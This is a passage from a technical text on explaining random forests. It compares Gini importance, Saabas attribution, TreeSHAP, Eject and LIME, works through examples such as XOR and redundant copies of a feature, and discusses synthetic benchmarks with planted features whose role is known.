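If the program considers all three features at every split, the forest uses only $x_3$. With two random candidates per split, $x_3$ is available for the first split in two thirds of the trees and is often available further down in the others. As a result, it accounts for more than five sixths of the total decrease in the Gini index. A faithful explanation must rank $x_3$ first, even though the rule refers only to $x_1$ and $x_2$. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome, because if $x_3$ is a total that a clerk computes from $x_1$ and $x_2$, altering only the recorded total can change the forest's prediction but not the true label.

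The redundant feature doesn't have to be an exact sum. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, trained forests to predict a number, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 1. The two true features had a correlation of 0.5. Three features outside the formula had a correlation of 0.8 with both true features and with each other. These three had the highest average importance scores over 1,000 runs.

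Each true feature has a correlation of 0.75 with $Y$, while each of the other three has a correlation of 0.8 because it carries information about both true features. Each of those three is therefore a better choice for the first split, although it adds nothing once $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known. When the researchers raised the correlation between the true features to 0.8 as well, the true features ranked highest. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, had already found that tree building itself favors correlated features.

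### Splits, impurity and interventions

In the loosest sense, a random forest uses a feature if at least one tree splits on it. Uninformative features can easily meet this criterion in a large forest, because trees often split on them near the bottom, where few examples remain and such a feature can separate those examples by luck. Some splits don't even affect the vote, because the nodes on both sides have the same majority label.

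Gini importance, also known as mean decrease in impurity, weights the splits by how much they achieve. For a forest of $T$ trees, each grown from $n$ examples, the importance of feature $j$ is

$$\text{Imp}(j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{t\text{ splits on }j}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta G(t)$$

In the eight-copies forest, this comes to 0.0625 for each feature, consistent with the interventional Shapley values. On real data, several biases distort it.

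The best-known bias in random forest importance measures favors features with many possible values. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, warned that these measures are unreliable when features differ in their scale of measurement or number of categories. Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, explain the reason mathematically. In a node of 100 examples, a continuous feature has 99 possible splits and a binary feature has only one, so the continuous feature is much more likely to separate the labels by chance.

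In one example, a continuous feature, a binary feature and random noise contribute equally to a numerical outcome. Fully grown trees can split on the binary feature only once along any path. After that, they can fit the noise only by splitting on the continuous feature. As the sample grows, the continuous feature's share of the importance approaches two thirds and the binary feature's approaches one third.

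Li and Melikechi's remedy is to add a tiny random number to each categorical feature before training, which gives it as many possible splits as a continuous one. They tested this on simulated data with 25 continuous and 25 binary features, where five of each type were relevant. In the simplest setting, the probability that a relevant feature outranked an irrelevant one rose from 0.80 to 0.94. On 51 real datasets, adding the noise barely changed the forests' prediction error.

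The forest does respond to the continuous feature where it has fitted noise, so some of the extra importance describes the model correctly. But Gini importance measures how well the splits separate the training labels, including separation that arises by chance and doesn't carry over to new data. Averaging over many trees also cancels much of the fitted noise's effect on the forest's output. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the expected bias toward noise features is larger in deep trees than in shallow ones.

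Masking can push the scores in the opposite direction. Sutera and colleagues note that when several candidates compete for each split, zero importance no longer implies that a feature is irrelevant to the label. In the forest that uses only $x_3$, the zero importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is correct for the forest but misleading about the rule.

Intervening on a feature tests more directly whether the output depends on it. In the eight-copies forest, changing $x_1$ alone moves the probability by 0.125 but changes no label. In the forest that uses only $x_3$, changing $x_1$ alone has no effect. But changing one feature at a time can miss redundant features. In the eight-copies forest, no single change affects a label, although the eight features together determine every label.

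### Credit along a decision path

Another way to assign credit to features is to trace a single prediction along the one path the example follows through each tree. An unpublished method by a developer named Saabas starts with the average output at the top of the tree and, at each split on the path, credits the change in output to the feature used there.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example in which the credit each feature receives depends on the order of the splits. A tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average prediction is 20. If the tree splits on fever first, the expected risk for someone with both symptoms rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80. Fever gets a credit of 20 and cough gets 40,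 though the two symptoms play identical roles. Splitting on cough first would reverse the credits.

TreeSHAP, their alternative, calculates Shapley values for trees. To find the expected output when only some features are known, it follows both branches at each split on an unknown feature and weights them by the number of training examples in each. The expected risk is 40 when only the fever is known and also when only the cough is known, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 30.

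The main argument for TreeSHAP is consistency: a feature's credit should not fall when its effect on the model grows. Lundberg and colleagues changed the example so that cough adds another 10 to the risk, and the cough split now comes first. Saabas's method lowers the credit for cough from 40 to 25, while TreeSHAP raises it from 30 to 35. They also showed the original tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, but this is evidence of what people find natural, not of faithfulness.

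In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) attribute the flaw in Saabas's method to considering features only in the order they appear on the path, instead of averaging over all orders as Shapley values do. In an infinite forest of fully grown random trees on binary features, every order would occur and the two methods would agree. Real forests are finite and use a criterion to choose splits, so the methods agree only partly.

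### Features that played no part in a prediction

Because TreeSHAP averages over branches, it can credit a feature that the tree didn't use for a particular prediction. Suppose a tree labels a mushroom poisonous if its odor is foul, and otherwise splits on spore color and labels it poisonous if the spores are green. Half of all mushrooms smell foul, and a tenth of the rest have green spores, so the average output is 0.55. For a mushroom with both a foul odor and green spores, the path ends after the split on odor, so the tree never checks spore color. But knowing either feature alone raises the expected output to 1, so TreeSHAP splits the 0.45 increase equally and credits each feature with 0.225.

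In *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) regard this as a defect. They propose that a feature should get zero credit for an example if the model doesn't use it to classify that example, a requirement they call the local dummy player property. Their method, Eject, also calculates Shapley values, but when it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it stops and returns the average output at that node. For the foul mushroom with green spores, Eject gives odor the full 0.45 and spore color zero.

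To see how much this matters in forests, they generated four datasets, each with 200 informative and 200 uninformative features. The averages of the informative features differed between the two classes by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation. For each dataset, they trained a forest of 10,000 trees on 240 examples and calculated explanations for 60 new ones. Accuracy was 80% on the hardest dataset and 100% on the other three. In all four, TreeSHAP gave credit to features that had played no part in classifying the example. This credit was sometimes large for informative features and was smaller for uninformative ones. Eject gave these unused features zero credit, as it is designed to do.

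The same pattern appeared in a forest that predicted breast cancer patients' two-year disease-free survival from the activity of 12,770 genes. This forest was only 68% accurate on new patients. TreeSHAP gave some genes that had played no part in a patient's classification about as much credit as it gave the average gene.

Campbell and colleagues conclude that Eject's explanations are more true to the model, while TreeSHAP's are closer to being true to the data. They suggest that an informative feature tends to have a similar effect wherever it appears in a forest, so its credit from unused branches adds up, whereas an uninformative feature's effects tend to cancel out. This plausibly explains the amounts of credit they found, but the unused branches are also part of the model, and credit from them doesn't necessarily reflect the generating process. The paper's introduction also reverses the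 position of Chen and colleagues, who regard interventional Shapley values as true to the model. In Campbell and colleagues' experiments, interventional values were nearly identical to TreeSHAP's and also gave credit to unused features.

### Trees that compute the same function

The mushroom tree could just as well split on spore color first and on odor second. It would give every mushroom the same label as before, but Eject would now give the full 0.45 to spore color. The same happens with fever and cough:

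| Method | Fever split first | Cough split first |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | Fever 20, cough 40 | Fever 40, cough 20 |
| Eject | Fever 40, cough 20 | Fever 20, cough 40 |
| TreeSHAP | Fever 30, cough 30 | Fever 30, cough 30 |

TreeSHAP does not always pass this test. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute the same function and whose first splits are almost equally good, so training could easily produce either. TreeSHAP ranks the two features in opposite orders for at least 27% of the data. In a second example, Eject's rankings differ between two equivalent trees for about 25% of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives a pair of equivalent trees for which TreeSHAP's results differ even on whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

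These failures affect the original, path-dependent version of TreeSHAP because its branch weights come from the structure of the tree. The interventional version replaces unknown features with values from a set of reference examples and runs the altered examples through the model. Its results depend only on the function the model computes, so equivalent trees always get the same explanation. It is slower with a large reference set, and like other interventional methods, it can evaluate the model on unrealistic combinations of features.

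If faithfulness means reporting which features the output depends on, the interventional version is more faithful. In the mushroom example, correcting a mistaken odor record would not change the label, because the tree would then split on spore color and still predict poison. Eject's explanation credits only odor, so it does not show that the prediction would stay the same. Eject is better suited to a narrower question, such as which of an applicant's records a lender's program consulted before rejecting the application.

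Experiments by Campbell and colleagues suggest that the two versions of TreeSHAP often agree closely. But they can rank features differently, so a published TreeSHAP result should specify the version. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes the path-dependent version as the most widely used because it is fast, although Filom and colleagues list the interventional version as the software's default.

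## How LIME explains a forest's prediction and where it goes wrong

TreeSHAP uses the trees themselves, but LIME needs only the forest's outputs, to which it fits a linear model called a surrogate. The surrogate's coefficients describe some forests exactly, but for others they rank the features wrongly, even with unlimited samples and a forest that makes no mistakes.

### The algorithm

LIME has versions for text, images and tables. The steps below follow *lime tabular*, the code for tables, with its default settings. Let $M$ be the number of features.

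1. Divide each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the examples. A categorical feature such as odor keeps its categories.
2. Create 5,000 samples, the first of which is the original input. For the others, treat each feature separately: pick a bin at random, in proportion to its share of the training data, and then a random value within that bin.
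3. Run every sample $x_i$ through the forest and record the predicted probability $f(x_i)$ of the class in question.
4. Recode each sample as zeros and ones. The code $z_{ij}$ is 1 if feature $j$ is in the same bin as in the original input, and 0 otherwise.
5. Give each sample a weight that shrinks with $k_i$, the number of features that have left their original bins:

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{k_i}{2w^2}\right),\qquad w=0.75\sqrt{M}$$

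6. Fit a linear model to the forest's outputs by weighted ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_i \pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_j\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

7. Keep the ten features with the largest absolute coefficients, fit the model again with only those, and display the result.

According to LIME's documentation, the program instead adds features to the model one at a time in the last step if the user asks for six features or fewer.

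A coefficient of 0.2 for "gill width between 4 and 6 mm" means the surrogate's predicted probability is 0.2 higher when gill width is in that range than when it is not.

The kernel width is $w$. The code computes the weight as the square root of $\exp(-D^2/w^2)$, where $D$ is the Euclidean distance between two rows of zeros and ones. Since $D^2$ is the number of features that differ, this is the same as the formula in step 5.

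LIME's default width is very large for a method meant to give local explanations. A sample that differs from the input in every feature has $k_i=M$, and its weight is $\exp(-1/1.125)$, or about 0.41, regardless of the number of features. Every sample therefore gets at least 41% of the original input's weight.

### What LIME computes with enough samples

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out the values that the coefficients approach as the number of samples grows. They assumed that LIME keeps all features, and they left out the ridge penalty, which hardly matters with 5,000 samples unless the kernel is narrow. Their formula can be rearranged as

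$$\beta_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)\mid z_j=1]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid z_j=1]}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi f(x)\mid z_j=0]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi\mid z_j=0]}$$

The first fraction is the forest's weighted average output over the samples in which feature $j$ stays in its original bin. The second is the same average over the samples in which it leaves that bin. LIME samples each feature independently, and each sample's weight is a product of one factor per feature, so the other features have the same distribution in both groups. The coefficient therefore measures the effect of feature $j$ alone, averaged over many values of the other features rather than at their values in the input.

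If the forest ignores feature $j$, the two averages are equal and the coefficient $\beta_j$ is zero. For a linear model that multiplies feature $j$ by $a_j$, $\beta_j$ is $a_j$ times the difference between the feature's mean in the original bin and the average of its means in the other bins. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so LIME's explanation of a forest is the average of its explanations of the trees.

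The last property makes it easy to work out the coefficients for the eight-copies forest, where about an eighth of the trees split on each copy. Suppose all eight features of the input are 1. A tree that splits on $x_1$ outputs 1 when $x_1$ stays at 1 and 0 when it changes, so its coefficient for $x_1$ is 1 and the others are 0. Averaging over the forest gives each feature a coefficient of about 0.125.

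This is exactly how far the forest's probability falls when someone changes one copy. The surrogate also reproduces the forest's output on every sample, because that output is a sum of eighths. Only $x_1$ generated the labels, so a researcher who graded LIME against the labeling rule would count seven of its eight coefficients as errors, even though the explanation is perfectly faithful to the forest.

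### Artifacts of trees

Trees are hard for LIME to explain when the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose every tree outputs 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both in their top quarters, and 0 otherwise. For an input with $x_1$ in its top quarter and $x_2$ in its bottom quarter, the forest outputs 0. Changing $x_1$ alone cannot alter this, but raising $x_2$ to its top quarter would change the output to 1. An explanation of this prediction should therefore rank $x_2$ first.

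LIME ranks $x_1$ first. In some of the samples where $x_1$ stays in the top quarter, $x_2$ happens to land there too, and the forest outputs 1. When $x_1$ leaves the top quarter, the output is always 0. Let $q=\exp(-1/(2w^2))$ be the factor by which each changed feature reduces a sample's weight. The coefficients are then

$$\beta_1=\frac{q}{1+3q},\qquad \beta_2=-\frac{1}{3(1+3q)}$$

With two features, $q$ is 0.64, so $x_1$ gets 0.22 and $x_2$ gets −0.11. The interventional Shapley values are 0.09 and −0.16, so $x_2$ ranks first by magnitude.

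Garreau and von Luxburg call such effects artifacts. They trained a tree on a function of two features that was flat except for one bump. At points far from the bump, where the tree's output was flat, LIME still gave the first feature a large coefficient because the points lined up with the bump along one axis. They expect this to matter less with many features, since points then line up less often, but adding irrelevant features doesn't help. With 18 irrelevant features added to the example above, the coefficients are 0.25 and −0.09, so the ranking is still wrong.

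*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) studies a model that switches between two formulas. Its output depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ if $x_6$ is negative, and on $x_3$ and $x_4$ if $x_6$ is positive. LIME attributes some of the prediction to $x_3$ and $x_4$ even when $x_6$ is negative, because many of its samples have a positive $x_6$. Shapley values do the same, and Amoukou and Brunel consider this a flaw in both methods. Whether it is an error depends on whether the question is about changing $x_3$ alone or changing it together with $x_6$. When $x_6$ is negative, changing $x_3$ alone has no effect on the prediction, but $x_3$ would matter if $x_6$ also became positive. LIME's coefficients don't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

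### A perfect model of XOR

In the two-coin example, the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is 1. This rule is called XOR, for "exclusive or". Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a forest computes the rule perfectly. For the input (1, 0), the forest outputs 1, and changing either feature changes the output to 0, so the forest depends on both features as strongly as it could.

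LIME's samples include four combinations of these features, all equally common:

| Sample | Features changed | Weight | Forest's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | None | $1$ | 1 |
| (1, 1) | $x_2$ | $q$ | 0 |
| (0, 0) | $x_1$ | $q$ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | Both | $q^2$ | 1 |

When $x_1$ keeps its value, the weighted average output is $1/(1+q)$. When $x_1$ changes, it is $q^2/(q+q^2)$, or $q/(1+q)$. The coefficient is the difference,

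$$\beta_1=\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

and $\beta_2$ is the same by symmetry. If all the weights were equal, $q$ would be 1 and both coefficients would be zero, since $x_1$ raises the output for one value of $x_2$ and lowers it for the other. The kernel prevents a complete cancellation by favoring samples in which $x_2$ is unchanged. But the default width grows with the number of features, so this protection weakens as irrelevant features are added:

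| Features in total | Coefficient of $x_1$ and of $x_2$ | Surrogate's output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.52 |

The forest computes the same function in every row and outputs 1 for this input. Interventional Shapley values would be 0.25 for each of the two features in all three rows.

Garreau and von Luxburg give the default width as $\sqrt{0.75M}$, which is slightly larger than the code's $0.75\sqrt{M}$. With their width, the coefficient would be even smaller, at 0.17 with two features and 0.017 with 20.

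### Sampling noise

These are the values LIME approaches with unlimited samples. A real run uses 5,000, so the coefficients vary from one run to the next. In the XOR example, the standard error of a coefficient is about $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or 0.014, which is small compared with 0.22 but not with 0.022.

With 20 features, 18 are irrelevant and should get a weight of zero. Instead, each gets a random positive or negative weight of about 0.014 in size. The largest of the 18 is typically around 0.03, which is more than either of the used features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, should get. By a normal approximation, at least one irrelevant feature outranks $x_1$ in about 70% of runs, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ take the top two places in only about 12%. LIME displays ten features by default, so at least eight of them will be irrelevant in every run.

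More samples would solve this particular problem. With 50,000, the standard error falls to about 0.0045, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ almost always come first. Someone who doesn't know the rule can check whether more samples are needed by running LIME several times with different random seeds. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) formalizes this idea. It estimates the distribution of each feature's attribution and treats the order of two features as stable only if their distributions are far enough apart. The user sets the threshold, which would need to be stricter for a medical diagnosis than for an exploratory analysis.

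A stable explanation can still be wrong. *ABLE* (2025) distinguishes stability, meaning that the explanation changes little with a new random seed or a tiny change to the input, from fidelity, meaning that the surrogate matches the model near the input. In the example with the top quarters, more samples only make LIME rank the wrong feature first more consistently. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports stability scores close to 1, the maximum, for LIME's usual linear surrogate, and attributes them partly to the surrogate being too inflexible to follow the model.

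### Bins and kernel width

LIME gives the same explanation, apart from noise, to any two inputs whose features fall in the same bins. Suppose a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the forest outputs 1 if it is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The bin boundaries are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The forest outputs 0 for 0.55 and 1 for 0.7, but both values are in the third bin, where LIME's coefficient is about 0.31. LIME therefore reports that the value 0.55 raised the output, when it is the reason the output is 0.

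The number of bins can also cause LIME to give a feature the model uses a coefficient near zero. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10, at an input near the center. The coefficients were clearly different from zero with four bins, but all close to zero with five bins for the same model, because the mean of the middle bin equals the average of the other four.

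Narrower bins make errors like the one at 0.55 less common, and the program can use ten bins per feature instead. But then only about 500 of the 5,000 samples share the input's bin for a given feature, rather than 1,250. If the output varies as much as before, this raises the standard error by about 44%.

Kernel width involves a similar trade-off. In the XOR example, a very narrow kernel makes $q$ nearly zero and the coefficient nearly 1, which is the effect of changing one feature. But the kernel then gives almost no weight to samples that differ from the input in more than one feature. With 20 binary features, only about one random sample in 50,000 differs in at most one, so a run with 5,000 samples will usually contain none apart from the input itself. The ridge penalty then pulls all the coefficients toward zero.

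Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels for this reason and consider the default satisfactory. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that the default is too wide to count as local. A wide kernel does make the coefficients easy to estimate, but they describe the forest's average behavior over most of the feature space. A user who wants to understand one prediction may instead be asking how the forest behaves near that input.

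The choice of kernel width can even decide whether a feature seems to count for or against a prediction. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 features each. When they halved LIME's kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Nobody knows the right signs for this forest, so the experiment cannot show which width was better.

### Inputs that never occur

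LIME samples each feature separately, so its samples lose the correlations between features. In the eight-copies data, all eight features always agree, but in LIME's samples they agree in only 2 of the 256 possible combinations, so more than 99% of the samples are inputs that could never occur. Smith, Acquesta and colleagues illustrate the problem in *Assessing the Fidelity of Explanations with Global Sensitivity Analysis* using iris flowers, whose petal length and petal width are closely related. When they sampled the two measurements independently, many of the points were far from any real flower.

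Impossible inputs are not always harmful. In the eight-copies forest they are what allows LIME to measure the effect of each copy. The difficulty is that the explanation then depends on how the forest behaves where neither training nor testing has constrained it. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies, and compare three forests for a case in which both are 1:

| The forest outputs 1 if | Coefficient of $x_1$ | Coefficient of $x_2$ |
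|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| both are 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| at least one is 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The three forests differ only on samples in which the copies disagree, so no test set of real data can tell them apart.

Each explanation is a reasonable description of its forest as a function, which is what someone needs to work out what would happen if a clerk mistyped $x_1$. But it is a weak basis for conclusions about cases that actually occur. When two features are near-copies, such as odor and spore color in the artificial mushroom data, the forest has at least a few training examples in which they disagree. If half of those mushrooms smell foul, odor and spore color disagree in 1% of the data but in half of LIME's samples, so half of the predictions used to fit the surrogate are for a kind of mushroom that is rare in the forest's training data.

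### How far the surrogate misses

A simple warning sign is a surrogate whose output differs from the forest's on the input being explained. In the XOR example with 20 features, the surrogate outputs 0.52 and the forest outputs 1.

The same thing happened with a real dataset. LIME's online tutorial includes a 500-tree forest that identifies iris species with a test accuracy of 96.7%. *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) compared the surrogates' outputs for this example with the forest's probabilities and found that they differed by more than 0.4 in about 20% of the explanations. The paper points out that users had no way of noticing, because LIME displayed the surrogate's coefficients but not its prediction.

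The code in *lime tabular* stores two values worth checking, the surrogate's prediction and its $R^2$, which is the share of the variation in the forest's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. In the XOR example, $R^2$ is 9% with two features and 0.1% with 20, so a user would see that the linear model explains little. A low $R^2$ doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong, since with 50,000 samples LIME ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ first despite the same poor fit. A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either, and White and d'Avila Garcez warn that such measures can be highly misleading about whether the coefficients correctly predict what would change the model's decision.

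Smith and colleagues, at Sandia National Laboratories, tried to find out whether interactions or correlations do more damage. They generated data from two formulas,

$$y=2x_1+3x_2+x_3+x_4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad y=2x_1+3x_2+x_3x_4$$

In half of the datasets, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were perfectly correlated. For each of the four combinations, they trained a random forest on 1,000 examples and averaged LIME's explanations, and separately SHAP's, over the whole training set. Correlation made the explanations less accurate, but the product $x_3x_4$ reduced their accuracy more.

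This agrees with the XOR calculation, where an interaction alone makes LIME fail. However, the study has a serious weakness as evidence about faithfulness, because it compared the explanations with Shapley values calculated from the formulas, not from the forests. Some of the errors may therefore come from the forests. The product also varies more than the sum it replaced, so the interaction was a larger part of the second formula than $x_3$ and $x_4$ were of the first.

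### Repairs

Researchers have proposed dozens of modified versions of LIME. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes many that change how LIME samples and others that replace its linear surrogate.

Shrestha and colleagues' method, HF-LIME, draws samples directly from a ball around the input instead of sampling the whole feature space and reweighting. It then fits a piecewise linear surrogate, whose slope can change at chosen points. They tested it on forests of 200 trees trained on five datasets, measuring the typical difference between surrogate and forest. At LIME's default kernel width, this difference was between 0.19 and 0.38 for LIME and between 0.04 and 0.09 for HF-LIME.

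Most of the improvement came from the sampling. An earlier method called LEMON, which also samples from a ball but keeps a linear surrogate, reduced the average error over the five datasets from 0.30 to 0.11. The flexible surrogate reduced it further, to 0.065. The test favored LEMON and HF-LIME because the researchers measured error on points drawn the same way as those methods' samples. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and it suggests that much of LIME's misfit comes from fitting one linear model to too much of the feature space.

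A useful explanation of a forest can only be so local, because the forest's output is constant between the thresholds where its trees split. In a small enough ball around the input, no feature has any effect, so every coefficient is zero. This correctly describes tiny changes to the input, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the forest made its prediction. The ball has to be large enough to reach some thresholds, and the explanation then depends on which thresholds it reaches.

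*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which can follow curved boundaries. The neural tree matched the original models better than both a linear surrogate and an ordinary decision tree on most of the datasets tested, but its fidelity score was below 0.9 on the iris and breast cancer data.

A surrogate that fits better does not automatically give better attributions. For the XOR forest at the input (1, 0), a surrogate with an interaction term can be perfect:

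$$f = 1 - z_1 - z_2 + 2z_1z_2$$

Getting one score per feature requires a choice about how to handle the last term. Splitting its coefficient equally gives each feature a score of −1 + 1 = 0, even though the forest depends on both. The surrogate contains all the necessary information, but the feature scores lose it. The same choice arises in HF-LIME, because it adds up the coefficients of all the terms that involve a feature. Its low error is therefore good evidence that the surrogate imitates the forest, but only indirect evidence that the attributions are faithful.

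Other fixes make the samples more realistic. According to the survey, one method samples from a generative model of the data, and another samples from a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the data. *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* (2025) proposes DL-LIME for a system that controls a radar. DL-LIME uses deep learning to account for correlated features.

Using realistic samples prevents the explanation from depending on impossible inputs, but it can make the explanation less faithful, as with observational Shapley values. Suppose a forest outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$, an exact copy of $x_1$. The two features are always equal in realistic samples, so the ridge penalty splits the weight between them, and each gets a coefficient of about 0.5. LIME's original sampling gives the correct coefficients, 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

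Amoukou and Brunel's alternative, R-LOCO, addresses features that matter only in another part of the feature space. It calculates LOCO scores, the losses from leaving out each feature, for every example and averages them within groups of examples that have similar scores. In the model that switches on $x_6$, this can separate the cases that use $x_1$ and $x_2$ from those that use $x_3$ and $x_4$. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group lies entirely within one region, the formulas of other regions do not affect its scores. They also show that the method cannot distinguish the regions when the output is $x_2$ for positive $x_1$ and $-x_2$ for negative $x_1$, because the scores are identical in both.

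Like LOCO, R-LOCO is less suited to showing what a particular forest does. On the eight-copies data, it would give all eight features a score of zero, because a new model could do without any one of them. LIME's score of 0.125 for each feature describes that forest better.

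## Designing synthetic features whose role is known

The forests in the LIME examples were invented, so it was clear what they computed. Researchers can't choose what a trained model computes, but they can design its data. They write the rule that generates the labels, add features whose role in that rule they know, train a model and compare its explanations with those roles. The attributions that an explanation should match are usually called the ground truth.

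The table lists six kinds of feature that researchers plant.

| Design | What researchers plant | What accuracy near 100% proves | Conflict it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Features unrelated to the label and to all other features | The noise features affect few predictions | The explanation ranks noise above a feature the model must use |
| Redundant copies | Exact or noisy copies of an informative feature | The model uses at least one feature from the group | The explanation credits the original, but the model uses a copy |
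| Interactions | Features that determine the label only in combination, as in XOR | The model uses all of them | The explanation gives almost no credit to features the model depends on |
| Rules that differ by region | A switch that decides which other features determine the label | The model uses the switch and the features of every large region | A local explanation credits features that matter only in another region |
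| Suppressors | A feature that measures the noise in another feature | The model uses the suppressor | The explanation gives the suppressor zero because it is unrelated to the label |
| Planted shortcuts | A mark, such as a watermark, that follows the label | Nothing about the mark, if other features also predict the label | The model uses the mark, but the explanation credits the other features |

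*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses the noise design. Its simplest dataset has 5,000 examples in three classes, each example with 20 features. Five features determine the class, apart from some random error, and the other 15 are noise. A neural network labeled 92.1% of the test examples correctly. By the same argument as for cap shape in the mushroom example, swapping the noise values between examples can change at most 15.8% of the network's predictions, twice its error rate.

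Random error in the labels weakens such proofs. Akhavan Rahnama discusses a version of XOR with ten normally distributed features, in which the odds of label 1 are $\exp(x_1x_2)$. When either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is near zero, the label is almost a coin toss, so even an ideal classifier would be right only about 63% of the time overall. No classifier can beat 50% without both features, so a model that reaches 63% must use both. But the accuracy bound guarantees only that replacing either one changes at least 13% of the model's predictions.

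When the rule for assigning labels differs by region, the designer needs to define carefully which features matter in each region. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) includes a design in which the features have weights 0, 1, 2 and so on if their values add up to more than zero, and the same weights in reverse order otherwise. The first feature has zero weight in one region and the largest weight in the other. Even where its weight is zero, changing it can push the sum below zero and switch the rule, and a ground truth made up of the weights would miss this effect. Small regions are also a problem, because accuracy barely depends on them. If a second rule applies to only 5% of the data, a model that guesses there can still be right 97.5% of the time.

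Designs that use shortcuts are the hardest to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs from birds in images where the background always indicated which animal was shown. The network was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, so they concluded that a correct explanation should highlight only the background. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) trained a model on the same images and found that it was also highly accurate on the animals alone, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been correct.

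### The data do not determine the model

The dog and bird images illustrate Akhavan Rahnama's blame problem, the main objection to synthetic ground truth. A bad score may be the fault of the model rather than the explanation. The problem is difficult to avoid because it is hard to prove that a model has learned the planted importance scores. According to *XAI-Units* (2025), the data generator of one benchmark, OpenXAI, comes with a proof that its attributions can be computed for the most accurate possible model. However, those attributions may not fit the imperfect models that training produces.

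Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in *AttributionLab*, with an example. They trained a neural network on two images, one per class. The first had a rectangle in the center and a smaller one near the top left edge. The second had a round object in the center and another near the lower right edge. The designers of such a dataset would count both objects in each image as ground truth. The network labeled both images correctly, and still did when only the edge objects were left. When only the central objects were left, it labeled just one image correctly. The researchers concluded that the network had not used the center at all.

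The experiment used two images, which were also the training data, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It also doesn't quite prove that the network ignored the central objects, since they may have affected the output too little to change a label. But the general point is sound and also applies to parts of objects. A network that recognizes squares may use the whole square, its straight sides or only its corners.

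*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and assumes that the regions a trained model uses match the shapes. The backgrounds are unrelated to the class, so an accurate model can't be using them as a substitute for the shapes. But the model may use only the corners of a square, and an explanation that correctly highlights just those corners would lose points for leaving out the rest.

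The exact size of each feature's importance is even less certain. In the dataset from *AGOP-IxG*, each class has its own five weights, and an example belongs to the class with the highest weighted sum. The ground truth for a class is based on that class's weights. If a feature had a weight of 1.5 for all three classes, it would add the same amount to every sum and never affect which was highest. A network trained on the labels would have no reason to use that feature, but it would still count as important in the ground truth.

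The objection applies to some of the six designs more than others. An accurate model must use both features of an XOR rule, and it can't depend much on pure noise, so these designs still allow some firm conclusions about the explanation method. For copies and shortcuts, accuracy doesn't show which feature the model uses. Researchers have responded by changing the labels, using models they can read, or measuring the trained model directly.

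### Labels that force a model to use a feature

Zhou and colleagues modify a real dataset so that a classifier needs a planted mark to reach high accuracy. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a classifier that uses only the original features can be right at most $\max(r, 1-r)$ of the time. They then add a mark, such as a watermark, according to the new labels. If a model's accuracy exceeds that limit by more than chance would explain, the model must be using the mark.

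The accuracy bound applies here, with the experimenter setting the otherwise unknown quantity $a$. With $r=0.5$, the original features are useless, and a model that is right 95% of the time must change at least 45% of its predictions when the marked region is replaced. With $r=0.8$, the minimum falls to 15%.

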